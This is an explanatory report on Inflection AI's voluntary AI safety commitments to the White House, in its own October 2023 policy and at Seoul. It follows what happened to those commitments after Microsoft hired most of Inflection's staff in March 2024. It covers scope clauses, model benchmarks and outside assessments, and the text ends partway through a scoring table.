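# Inflection AI's White House safety commitments after Microsoft's 2024 license-and-hire deal

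## What happened to Inflection AI in March 2024?

Inflection AI is an artificial intelligence company from Palo Alto, California, known mainly for its chatbot, Pi. On 21 July 2023, it was one of seven companies that made the White House commitments, eight voluntary promises on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's chief executive and chief scientist. Almost everyone else at the company also joined Microsoft, which paid for a license to use Inflection's technology. Microsoft did not buy Inflection AI, which still exists under the same name and kept the models it had built.

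A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. It is not a contract, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own, so whether it is kept depends largely on who feels bound by it. Inflection AI had made such promises, and in March 2024 the people who had run the company left it.

### The company before the deal

The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal, and its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the fullest public account. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Simonyan, the chief scientist, had led research there on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Hoffman, a co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn, joined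 the board.

Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies when they struck the deal. He had been a Microsoft director since 2017 and announced his departure only in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board* (2026). Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, pointed out that Hoffman would have had to recuse himself from an ordinary acquisition, and asked how this deal had come about.

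Inflection released Pi, short for "personal intelligence", in May 2023 as a free companion that could act as coach, confidante or sounding board. The company advertised Pi's emotional intelligence as much as its accuracy. Pi ran on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it) that Inflection trained itself. The newest at the time of the deal was Inflection-2.5, which did fairly well against OpenAI's models in the benchmark results that Inflection published. The CMA ranked Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by web visits from the UK in February 2024, with at most 5% of the total, and found that it was not gaining on its rivals.

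Inflection AI seemed well funded in the summer of 2023. On 29 June, Inflection AI (2023) announced a $1.3 billion funding round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia, which brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. The company was also building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips with the cloud provider CoreWeave, and called it the largest AI cluster in the world. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*, Inflection did not separate cash from other forms of value, such as credits for computing services, so it is unclear how much of the $1.3 billion was cash. Still, investors valued the company at $4 billion, and it looked like a serious contender to build the most capable models when it made its promises to the White House three weeks after the announcement.

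Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the business affects and a stated public purpose. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), in *An Inflection point*, gave the purpose as developing AI products that improve human well-being and productivity, while "working for the common good" and benefiting current and future generations. They tied the choice to a "safety-first approach" and called the legal form a modest step. It is modest because the purpose is broad enough to fit almost any useful product and contains no duty to test a model or publish the results. The status survived the deal, and Sean White, the new chief executive, still called Inflection a public benefit company (White, in *Redefining the Future of AI*).

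### Five agreements in place of a purchase

Lawyers have not settled on a name for what Microsoft did. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls it a "pracquisition" because the result is practically an acquisition. Others call it a "reverse acquihire" or a "HALO", for "hire and license out". A plainer name is "license-and-hire deal", in which a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. In the older acquihire, the buyer also wants the staff but buys the whole company to get them, and all the shareholders receive their portion of the price. Pittock, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, describes the reverse version, in which the talent leaves and the products stay in an independent firm or a "husk" subsidiary. In this case, Microsoft was the hiring company, and Inflection remained with its name, its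 property and a new, much smaller staff.

Talks with Suleyman had apparently gone on for months, according to a Bloomberg report that Robison cites, but the last stage went quickly. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, Microsoft's board papers are dated 12 March, and the announcement came a week later. The CMA lists five agreements.

The first was a set of job offers that Microsoft made to all of Inflection's employees. To accept, an employee had to leave Inflection and sign a new contract, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, told Microsoft's employees that "several members" of the team were joining, while the CMA said almost all of them did. The CMA redacted the exact number from its published decision, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay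 Inflection AI $650 Million* reported that most of Inflection's 70 staff had gone. Microsoft stressed to the CMA that these were individual choices, and some people did stay or take jobs elsewhere. But the two companies had also made a joint undertaking aimed at keeping the team together, which the CMA traces to the letter of intent. The terms of that undertaking are also redacted from the published decision.

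Inflection also granted Microsoft a non-exclusive license to its technology, which Inflection remains free to use and to license to anyone else. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* contrasted this with Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, which were exclusive at the time. The license covers Inflection's intellectual property as of the agreement date, including everything relevant to developing its models and chatbots. Under that wording, it doesn't cover anything Inflection built later, though the CMA removed part of its description of the license.

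Accounts differ on what the license was for. The Information, the technology news site that first reported the price, described it mostly as a right to sell Inflection's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted its new staff to be able to use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Hutchinson's explanation is that a license fee lets the start-up's board present the deal as a genuine sale of rights and sends some money to the investors, who might otherwise sue the board and the founders for giving the company's value away. All three may be true. The purpose matters for a safety promise because a company that sells access to Inflection-2.5 is giving customers use of the model, while one that only wants protection from lawsuits may never run it.

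Microsoft made its job offers conditional on the third agreement, a waiver and release. Before the team left, Inflection and its shareholders, who had the most obvious private grounds to complain, gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring in return for a separate payment.

Microsoft was already a lender to Inflection, and the fourth agreement raised the balance available to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how the company could use the funds. Siegler, on the website Spyglass, and Maginative both put the renegotiated line of credit at $140 million.

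The fifth was a transition services agreement, under which a team of the employees Microsoft had just hired from Inflection would give Inflection engineering and technical support for a limited period. Inflection owned its models, but its new staff needed help from Microsoft's employees to keep the business running.

### The price

The CMA removed the sums from its decision, so the figures here come from press reports. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed source, reported that Microsoft would pay $620 million for the license and around $30 million for the waiver. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that both companies confirmed the license fee, and puts the waiver at $33 million. The headline's larger figure comes from a source who also counted the pay packages. Suleyman's package included Microsoft stock that vests over ten years.

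Part of the money was to go to Inflection's investors. Those from the first funding round were reportedly to get back $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, and those from the 2023 round $1.10. Hutchinson cites rounds of $225 million and $1.3 billion, so the payouts would come to almost $1.77 billion, far more than Microsoft's two payments. Yet according to an internal document that Fast Company saw, Inflection expected to spend only $380 million on buying back shares. Unspent cash, which Siegler presumed the company still had a good deal of, may explain some of the gap, as may investors who kept their shares or who had paid in credits. Nobody has published the full accounts, but the investors got their money back with a modest gain, and most of the publicly known payments were for the license.

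### What moved and what stayed

The division of the company looked like this, on the evidence that the CMA and Bloomberg published.

| | Went to Microsoft | Stayed with Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| People | Almost all staff, including Suleyman and Simonyan | A few employees; Hoffman as a director; White as the new chief executive |
| Know-how | The team's shared experience, projects and ways of working | Temporary support from the former team |
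| Models and other technology | Permission to use them, as they stood at signing | Ownership, and the right to license them to others |
| Pi | Nothing | The service, its users and their data, and the brand |
| Computing power | Access to computing clusters, on terms the CMA removed | Some remaining capacity, part of which Inflection tried to shed |
| Legal entity | No shares | Inflection AI, Inc., still a public benefit corporation |

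The items in the right-hand column are worth less than their number suggests. AI models become outdated quickly, and the CMA reasoned that rights in them are unlikely to hold their value unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing the product. This was a large part of why it classed the deal as a merger, which it then cleared. Hutchinson says more bluntly that a non-exclusive license in theory lets a start-up sell the same technology to others, but the benefit shrinks greatly without the engineers who made it. The US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) has described a general risk that start-ups in such deals stay formally independent but lose the capabilities their plans depended on.

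Keeping a promise to test new models for dangers before release requires computing power and people who know how the models work. After March 2024, Inflection was still legally the company that had made such promises, but it had lost most of the people who could have kept them. Bloomberg reported that it was also trying to pass on some of its computing capacity and asking CoreWeave for a partial refund.

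### The reasons each side gave

Microsoft publicly explained the deal in terms of the people it was hiring. Nadella, its chief executive, set up a new division, Microsoft AI, to run the company's assistant, Copilot, and its other consumer AI products, with Suleyman as its head and Simonyan as chief scientist. Fortune's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (2024) gives a more specific reason. It reports Nadella saying that initial training was not sufficient and that "the post-training step may be everything". Post-training is the later stage, in which developers shape how a model behaves towards its users. Copilot had been giving users bizarre and sometimes harmful answers that February, and Fortune presented the new team's skill in post-training as critical to fixing the problem.

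Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because doing so would have brought no material synergies. It said it already had Copilot and had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons "to an extent" and that some pointed to additional motives, but the published text omits those motives.

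Microsoft's answer that it did not want Pi does not fully explain the deal's form. A buyer that wants only the staff can purchase a company and close its product, as buyers in ordinary acquihires did for years. Hutchinson explains that hiring the staff without buying the company requires no US merger filing, waiting period or merger agreement, so the hiring company gets its engineers at once. Robison could not imagine Microsoft acquiring Inflection at that time without a challenge from regulators, and The Information reported that Microsoft did not want people to see the plan as an acquisition. None of this proves that Microsoft chose the form to avoid review.

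Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, told Bloomberg that the company had not found an effective business model. GeekWire's *In mind-bending chat with deepfake digital twin* reported an interview in which Hoffman, another founder, said that Suleyman wanted to build a consumer product at scale, which would take "years and years" to become a business. Hoffman said a start-up had a better opportunity in selling developers access to its models. Microsoft could afford to wait for the consumer product to make money. The remaining company would turn to business customers.

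Inflection AI's announcement, *The new Inflection* (2024), presents the shift to a business offering as "long planned". There is little evidence for this. The CMA reviewed Inflection's internal documents and found very few from before the deal that discussed such an offering, and those described it as secondary to the personal chatbot. The company was in the early stages of planning a business offering, which became its main plan when the people behind the chatbot left.

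### Safety in the public accounts of the deal

Neither company mentioned the July 2023 White House commitments when it announced the deal. Nadella ended his memo with the hope of bringing AI's benefits to everyone "safely and responsibly". Inflection AI's announcement named two departing founders but did not say that most of the staff were leaving too. It assured users that the company's privacy and data policies remained "in place and unchanged", but gave no such assurance about the White House commitments.

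The press reports on the price and terms do not mention the commitments either, and the published text of the CMA decision mentions safety only as one quality of a chatbot among others, such as speed and price. The regulator's task was to judge the effect on competition, so it had no reason to ask what Inflection had told the US government. The published text also omits passages that could in principle include a clause on safety, such as part of what the license grants and a further undertaking by Inflection in the waiver agreement. Neither company has said publicly that Microsoft agreed to take over any of Inflection's safety promises.

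## What did Inflection promise, and which of its models did the promises cover?

Inflection made its safety promises in three texts, and it joined the last one after most of its staff had left. In July 2023 it agreed to the White House commitments, whose full wording appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). That October, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described the company's own practices. In May 2024, two months after the Microsoft deal, Inflection agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (the Seoul commitments).

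The White House promises about specific models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best. Inflection never published a result showing that one of its models was that powerful. The October policy had no such limit, and most of the promises an outsider can check come from it. The table gives each promise a number, and the first eight follow the White House's numbering.

| No. | Text | Promise | Models covered |
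|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White House | Red-team models, with staff and outside experts | Major new releases beyond the frontier |
| 2 | White House | Share information on risks with companies and governments | No model named |
| 3 | White House | Protect unreleased model weights | Models beyond the frontier |
| 4 | White House | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Systems beyond the frontier |
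| 5 | White House | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Public systems beyond the frontier |
| 6 | White House | Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and proper uses | Significant new releases beyond the frontier |
| 7 | White House | Prioritise research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | No model named |
| 8 | White House | Build frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | No particular model |
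| 9 | October policy | Have an independent safety team review models, and launch none that fails | Any model |
| 10 | October policy | Open a bug bounty to the public by the end of 2023 | No limit |
| 11 | October policy | Publish a technical safety paper | No limit |
| 12 | October policy | Supply safety documentation with each new model | Every new release |
| 13 | October policy | Expand specialist red-teaming to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | No limit |
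| 14 | October policy | Publish research on the effects of personal AI around the start of 2024 | No limit |
| 15 | Seoul | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Frontier models |
| 16 | Seoul | Set limits on severe risk, and stop work on a model that cannot stay below them | Frontier models |
| 17 | Seoul | Assign people and resources to the work, and report on it publicly | Frontier models |
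| 18 | Seoul | Explain any change of approach in public | Frontier models |

### The White House commitments

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The companies promised to pay particular attention to whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computers, control physical equipment or copy itself, and to societal harms such as bias. The weights in promise 3 are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer. Promise 6 was to publish a report on each significant new release, including the results of its safety tests.

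Some of these promises are hard to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of the researchers independently scored every company. The two scorers agreed 76% of the time, and the researchers named the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. They found commitment 7 especially vague because the companies only "commit generally" to aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children.

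The companies also did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI. A company could find a problem in testing and launch the model anyway without breaking promise 1.

The scope clause mostly determines how much of the list ever applied to Inflection. "Where commitments mention particular models", the clause limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are the language models GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google) and Titan (Amazon), and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. A language model had to be more powerful than all of its rivals, so one that was more powerful than Claude 2 and PaLM 2 but less powerful than GPT-4 did not qualify.

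The phrase "within scope" or "in scope" appears in the promises on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, but not in those on information sharing, societal research or society's greatest challenges.

A limit of this kind made some sense for the seven companies that signed, because the White House was asking them about the models they would build next. According to a comment published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the signatories included most of the actors with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems.

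The companies also "intend" the promises "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause sets no end date, and it doesn't specify which country's regulations would count or who would judge whether they cover enough of the same ground. Congress had passed no such law by March 2024, so the commitments were still in effect when Inflection's team left. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

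Newer rules overlap with parts of the White House list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, refers to both California's Senate Bill 53 and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. But the list ranges from insider threats to early cancer detection, so a company could not easily claim that a law on severe risks had replaced all of it.

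The White House text has no provision for a signatory that changes ownership, loses its staff or leaves the field. It has no clause on successors and doesn't require signatories to notify the government of a sale or a license. The promise most relevant to the deal restricts access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, but it covered only models beyond the frontier, so it put no obvious limit on what Inflection could license to Microsoft.

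Read literally, the promises stayed with Inflection AI. Only new regulation would end them, regardless of how many people the company employs or what it sells. A signatory that stopped building large models would therefore remain a signatory indefinitely, but the scope clause would leave it with very little to do.

### What Inflection promised in its own words

Inflection described its promises in broader terms than the White House did. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), a blog post from the day of the announcement, has a short list of commitments that begins with "Challenge and red-team everything". The company wrote that its safety team tested its models continuously, that it kept a public list of its product's known limitations, and that a paper on the safety of its systems was "forthcoming". The post introduces the White House effort as an approach to "the very largest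 AI models" and links to the full text, but it does not mention that most of the detailed promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. An ordinary user of Pi would probably have concluded that the promises covered Pi.

The October policy came about because the UK government wanted to know what the companies were doing before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government asked leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas, including model evaluations, security and misuse. The page lists policies from the same seven companies that had gone to the White House in July.

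Inflection's firmest promise was about evaluations. An in-house safety team would review each candidate model before launch, and failure to meet the company's internal standards "will bar a model from launch". Inflection called the team "independent and expert", said it was not beholden to any product or technical team, and gave it the power to delay a launch or scrap a feature. The promise tied test results to the release decision, which Ee and O'Brien had found the White House text did not do. But the check was still internal, and the company could rewrite the standards at any time. The policy gives examples of what the standards restricted, such as harmful information and explicit content, but no pass mark.

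The bug bounty had the clearest deadline. Inflection intended to open the program to the public "prior to the end of the year". Since July, it had been running a closed pilot in which invited security researchers looked for software vulnerabilities and new ways of prompting the model into bad behaviour.

Inflection had already promised a safety paper several times without giving a date. In its technical memo *Inflection-1* (2023), the company promised to describe Pi's safety training in a separate memo. It repeated the plan in the post that launched the model and in the July blog post, and by October it was calling a "more in-depth technical safety paper" its "next milestone" in reporting on its models.

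The company also said it was setting up a process to provide "applicable safety documentation" with "each new model released by Inflection". The word "applicable" leaves the company considerable discretion. Even so, this is one of the easiest promises to test, since anyone can check whether a model release includes a safety document.

Inflection had already begun small-scale specialist red-teaming. It had worked with mental health professionals on difficult conversations and had looked into whether its models posed a biosecurity risk. It said an expansion to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was "now underway", but gave no date and didn't specify which results would count as dangerous. The policy is stronger on the risks of companionship, which fits Inflection's product, an AI confidante. The company was building a research team on the psychological and social effects of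 personal AI and expected to release its research "as we enter 2024".

Many of the policy's routines depended on particular people. The legal team and the chief executive reviewed all training data together. The safety team monitored the platform around the clock, and automatic "tripwires" alerted on-call experts to suspicious patterns of use. The policy has no provision for what would happen if those people left, and no duration clause. Much of it is a description of current practice, which is weaker than a promise to continue. Inflection also did not name a dangerous capability at which it would stop scaling up its models, although "responsible capability scaling" was the first area of its answer.

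### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korea announced that 16 organisations, including Inflection, had agreed to a new set of promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes a supporting statement from Reid Hoffman, described as a co-founder of Inflection, but none from Sean White, the new chief executive. Hoffman called the commitments a crucial step forward and ended by looking forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" at the coming summit in France.

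The signatories' main obligation was to produce that framework. It had to explain how a company assesses the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also had to define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with specific examples and an explanation of how the company chose the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below these thresholds, the company would not develop or release the model. These requirements were far more specific than anything in Inflection's October policy. The signatories also promised to give the work "sufficient resources", although Inflection had just lost nearly all its staff.

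The text also lists current best practices that the companies affirmed, and the list repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item. The remaining company therefore affirmed very similar commitments in its own name two months after Suleyman's team left in March 2024. That weakens the argument that the July 2023 commitments belonged in spirit to his team and left with it.

The Seoul text's promises about models cover only frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold is slightly lower than the one in the July 2023 text, since a model that only equals the best would count. But Inflection was moving away from models that would meet it. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in November that White had told TechCrunch the company was not focused on cutting-edge models, which cost billions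 of dollars' worth of chips to train.

It is unclear whether a company without a frontier model still had to publish a framework. Each organisation had to publish one by a fixed date, whether or not it had a new model. But the framework was meant to show how the company had handled its frontier models, and a company without any might argue that it had nothing to show.

Under the text, signatories whose approach changed were to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This provision was not written for license-and-hire deals, but it is the closest any of the three texts comes to an exit clause. A company that had given up frontier models could at least publish a notice saying so and explaining why. The UK government added more organisations to the list of signatories in February 2025, but the commitments include no procedure for leaving. METR's *Frontier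 AI Safety Policies* still lists Inflection among the signatories without a published framework.

### Testing the models against the scope clause

Inflection compared three of its four main models with GPT-4. The White House did not say how to measure "overall more powerful", so the test has to use benchmark scores, which the company selected and mostly produced itself. This is less of a problem than usual because a developer wants its model to look good, and all three models trailed GPT-4 even in Inflection's own figures.

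Inflection-1 was already powering Pi when the companies made their promises about new releases at the White House. Inflection had announced the model a month earlier, in June 2023. It scored 72.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 and 78.3% for the large version of PaLM 2. On school mathematics problems, it scored 62.9% and GPT-4 scored 92.0%. Inflection called it the best model among those trained with a similar or smaller amount of computation, but ranked it behind PaLM 2 and GPT-4 overall.

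Inflection-2 came closer to meeting the clause that required a model to be more powerful than every released rival, but it still fell short. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), posted on 22 November, called it the "second most capable LLM in the world today". The company had trained it on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips with about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as Google had used for PaLM 2. It beat PaLM 2 on most of the standard tests and Claude 2 on MMLU, but it did not beat GPT-4.

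Inflection released Inflection-2.5 twelve days before the Microsoft announcement. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) put the model's average performance at more than 94% of GPT-4's, with 40% as much computation for training. Inflection-1 had reached about 72% on the same scale. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) was surprised by the computation figure because he was not aware that OpenAI had published the amount it used for GPT-4, and The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4* describes the figure as an estimate. Only the performance claim matters for the scope clause, and it still puts Inflection-2.5 below the clause's threshold.

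The word "current" in the clause could mean the frontier of July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, or the frontier at the time of each new release. By early March 2024, Willison counted four new models from four companies that scored near or above GPT-4, so the frontier would have been higher by then than in July 2023. Inflection-2.5 fell short of the frontier under either reading.

The two readings could lead to different answers for Inflection 3.0, which the remaining company released in October 2024. In *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*, White (2024) advertised up to twice the performance for the price on Intel's chips, but gave no test scores and no comparison with GPT-4. Inflection AI's developer pages describe one version for conversation and another for following instructions, also without scores. They also offer a preview of version 3.1, which the company built by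 further training one of Meta's Llama models.

If the clause refers to the frontier at the time of a model's release, it almost certainly did not cover Inflection 3.0, because Inflection had stopped trying to build frontier models and is very unlikely to have surpassed the best ones. If it refers to the frontier of July 2023, it is impossible to be sure, because by late 2024 a model no longer had to be exceptional to beat the July 2023 version of GPT-4.

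The White House changed the clause within two months. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set a new threshold for them, covering models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the promise. This was probably because several of the new companies had models much weaker than GPT-4, so the July clause would have exempted nearly everything they released. The duration clause stayed the same. The new text was looser in one respect, since companies had to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

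Inflection's results come out very differently under the two versions.

| Model | Released | Published result against GPT-4 | July 2023 clause | September 2023 clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | 72.7% against 86.4% on MMLU | Outside | Outside, as the existing model |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | Second to GPT-4 | Outside | Inside |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | Over 94% of GPT-4's average | Outside | Inside |
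| Inflection 3.0 | October 2024 | None | Almost certainly outside if the frontier moves, unknown if it does not | Unknown without scores |

Inflection-2 fits the September clause because Inflection called it "substantially more capable" than Inflection-1, and the company presented Inflection-2.5 as a further upgrade. But Inflection was one of the first seven companies, which signed in July, and the September document doesn't address them. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope" in September, which could suggest that the new scope applied to every company, but the safer assumption is that each group made the promises in the text it agreed to.

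### Did Inflection owe anything for a released model?

Under a strict reading, the White House's model-specific promises did not cover any model Inflection released before the deal. Inflection-1, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 were all weaker than GPT-4, so Inflection could have skipped outside red-teaming, a public report and a bug bounty for each of them without breaking its promises. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, a legal summary from the time, reads the limit even more broadly, describing the commitments as a whole as covering models more powerful than the industry frontier.

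The promises still had substance in July 2023, because they were about models that did not exist yet. In its November announcement, Inflection looked forward to training "even larger models" on its full cluster of chips and invited engineers to join while it scaled up by a factor of 100. A model like that might well have passed GPT-4, and five of the eight commitments would then have applied to it in full. Inflection had not broken those five commitments, but after the deal it stopped building the only kind of model that would have brought them into effect.

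There are good reasons to read the clause less strictly. It begins "Where commitments mention particular models", and those words would have no purpose if it limited the whole list. Information sharing, research on societal risks and support for work on society's greatest challenges do not depend on the release of any particular model, and neither does the first commitment's general pledge to advance safety research. All of these applied to Inflection from the first day, and the deal did not end them. They are also the vaguest items in the text. A company would find it difficult to break a promise to "commit generally" to something, so these commitments are a poor test of whether the remaining company kept its word.

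Inflection's own behaviour is better evidence against the strict reading. In October 2023 it presented the pilot bug bounty as something it had done since the July commitments, and described its expert red-teaming as "consistent with" them. It had no model beyond GPT-4 at the time, so the strict reading required neither. Inflection also mentioned the commitments when it announced Inflection-2, and boasted that it was the first company to sign up. Even if it was only doing more than it had to, it had taken credit for the commitments in connection with models below the threshold, so it could not easily claim later that they had never applied to those models.

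Outside assessors have not applied the threshold either. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, whether or not it was ahead of the industry. They reasoned that the September text concerned each company's most advanced model, that the July text named several flagships, and that many companies make their flagship central to most of their AI products. The July text supports this only weakly, because it named those flagships as models that a new model had to surpass to be covered. Still, scoring flagships is a reasonable way to compare 16 companies, and it probably comes closer than the threshold to what the public thought the companies had promised.

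None of this affects the October policy, which has no clause about GPT-4 or any other rival. The word "frontier" appears in its title and in the sentence on what a model must pass before a public launch, but that is a weak reason to read a similar limit into it. Inflection was describing the safety team, monitoring and bug bounty it already had, and the only models it had were its own. The policy barred the launch of "a model" that failed its tests and promised safety documentation for each new model Inflection released. Safety documents should therefore have come with Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, which were made by the team that wrote the policy, and with Inflection 3.0, which the company released after that team had left.

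## What did the remaining company do about its promises?

Inflection AI never publicly withdrew its promises after the Microsoft deal, and in November 2024 it told a reporter that they still stood. But it published very little that would let anyone check whether it was keeping them. There is no public sign of the technical safety paper it announced in 2023, or of the safety framework due in February 2025. In January 2025 the company described its safety work in an email to researchers, but nobody outside the company has verified that description. In the email, the company claimed less about testing by outside experts than it had in 2023.

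### From business customers back to Pi

Sean White's first plan for Inflection was to sell to businesses. The company released Inflection 3.0 for them in October 2024, and a month later White told the news site TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer competing to build next-generation models. As a result, Inflection's model-specific promises to the White House applied to almost nothing. The October 2023 policy still applied, since it had no exception for models sold to businesses.

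Inflection kept Pi. Its early 2026 job advertisement for a *Product Lead, Safety Systems & Trust* describes the company's work as two products, Pi and a platform that gives developers access to its language models.

On 21 July 2026, exactly three years after the White House announcement, Inflection AI (2026) made Pi central to its plans again. It launched Inflection AI Labs to run public experiments and research. The first experiment, Pi Journeys, is meant to help people through life changes such as becoming a parent, caring for someone or growing older, and it takes their contacts and relationships into account. Inflection also improved Pi's voice and memory and added tools for shopping and reminders.

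The company said that Pi now ran on "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, and Inflection did not say whose models it had started from. The Pi models could be based on Inflection-2.5 or on another developer's model, as the preview of version 3.1 was based on Meta's Llama. Further training can change how a model behaves, so the original developer's safety test results may no longer hold. Inflection mentioned neither safety testing nor its commitments in the announcement.

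### What Inflection told people who asked

For the first anniversary of the White House commitments, in July 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. According to Wang and colleagues, six companies replied and Inflection did not. Inflection had joined the Seoul commitments only two months earlier. Why it did not reply is unknown, but it may have had nobody left to write an answer.

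Four months later Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and it was unclear whether companies would keep their promises to President Biden. FedScoop asked all 16 signatories for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, and a spokesperson added that it would be among the "active participants in the forefront of safe and responsible AI". Few companies were as direct. Scale AI said it intended to follow through and Nvidia said its position had not changed, while Microsoft and Anthropic declined to comment. But Inflection gave no examples of what it was doing, and White had said that same month that it was leaving the race that most of the commitments were about.

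The fullest answer came in January 2025. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, had asked signatories in December about their progress on the White House commitments and on a 2024 accord against deceptive AI content in elections. It told each company what it had already found, and for Inflection it wrote "No materials found" under both headings, although the company had published a blog post and a policy on the subject in 2023.

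Inflection replied on 16 January, the day of the deadline, in an email included in the Brennan Center's file of company replies (2025). It went through all eight White House commitments, quoting a short version apparently taken from the White House's fact sheet. The fact sheet refers to companies' "AI systems" in general and does not limit the commitments to models beyond the frontier. Inflection did not argue that most of the commitments didn't apply to its models, though it could have, which is further evidence that it read them as covering what it built.

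Inflection's answers varied widely in substance. It wrote that it encrypted model weights in storage and in transit, and that only authorised staff who had passed extra background checks could handle them. It admitted that it had no formal watermarking system. On addressing society's greatest challenges, it named no project but described how it would evaluate one before committing resources. The Brennan Center had asked for links to public evidence, and Inflection supplied none.

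Inflection wrote that it was "publicly releasing" a safety benchmark dataset, a set of test questions that other developers could use on their own models, but it didn't name the dataset or say where to find it. Wang and colleagues, whose search ended two weeks before this statement, had found no evidence of the company's own contributions to safety research. Inflection may have released the dataset later, or the researchers may have missed it.

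Inflection did not answer the half of the researchers' request about elections, even though it had written in July 2023 that keeping AI out of the democratic process was vital. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated signatories only on the elections accord and accepted each company's claims without checking them. Inflection's account of the White House commitments therefore still rests only on the company's word.

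### How Wang and colleagues scored Inflection

The most systematic outside check is the study by Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators using public evidence up to 31 December 2024, more than nine months after the Microsoft deal. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they collected the company's own documents and ran an automated search for anything they had missed. Two people scored each combination, and each gave a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

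A company scored one point on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. The researchers acknowledge this and note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

Inflection earned 11 of 30 points, or 36.7%. The average was 53.3% in the results section of both versions of the paper, though the conference version's abstract gives 54% and the longer version's gives 53%. Inflection's score is the same in both versions.

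| Commitment | Inflection's points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Reports of weaknesses by outsiders | 1 of 2 | The closed pilot bug bounty of 2023 |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default |
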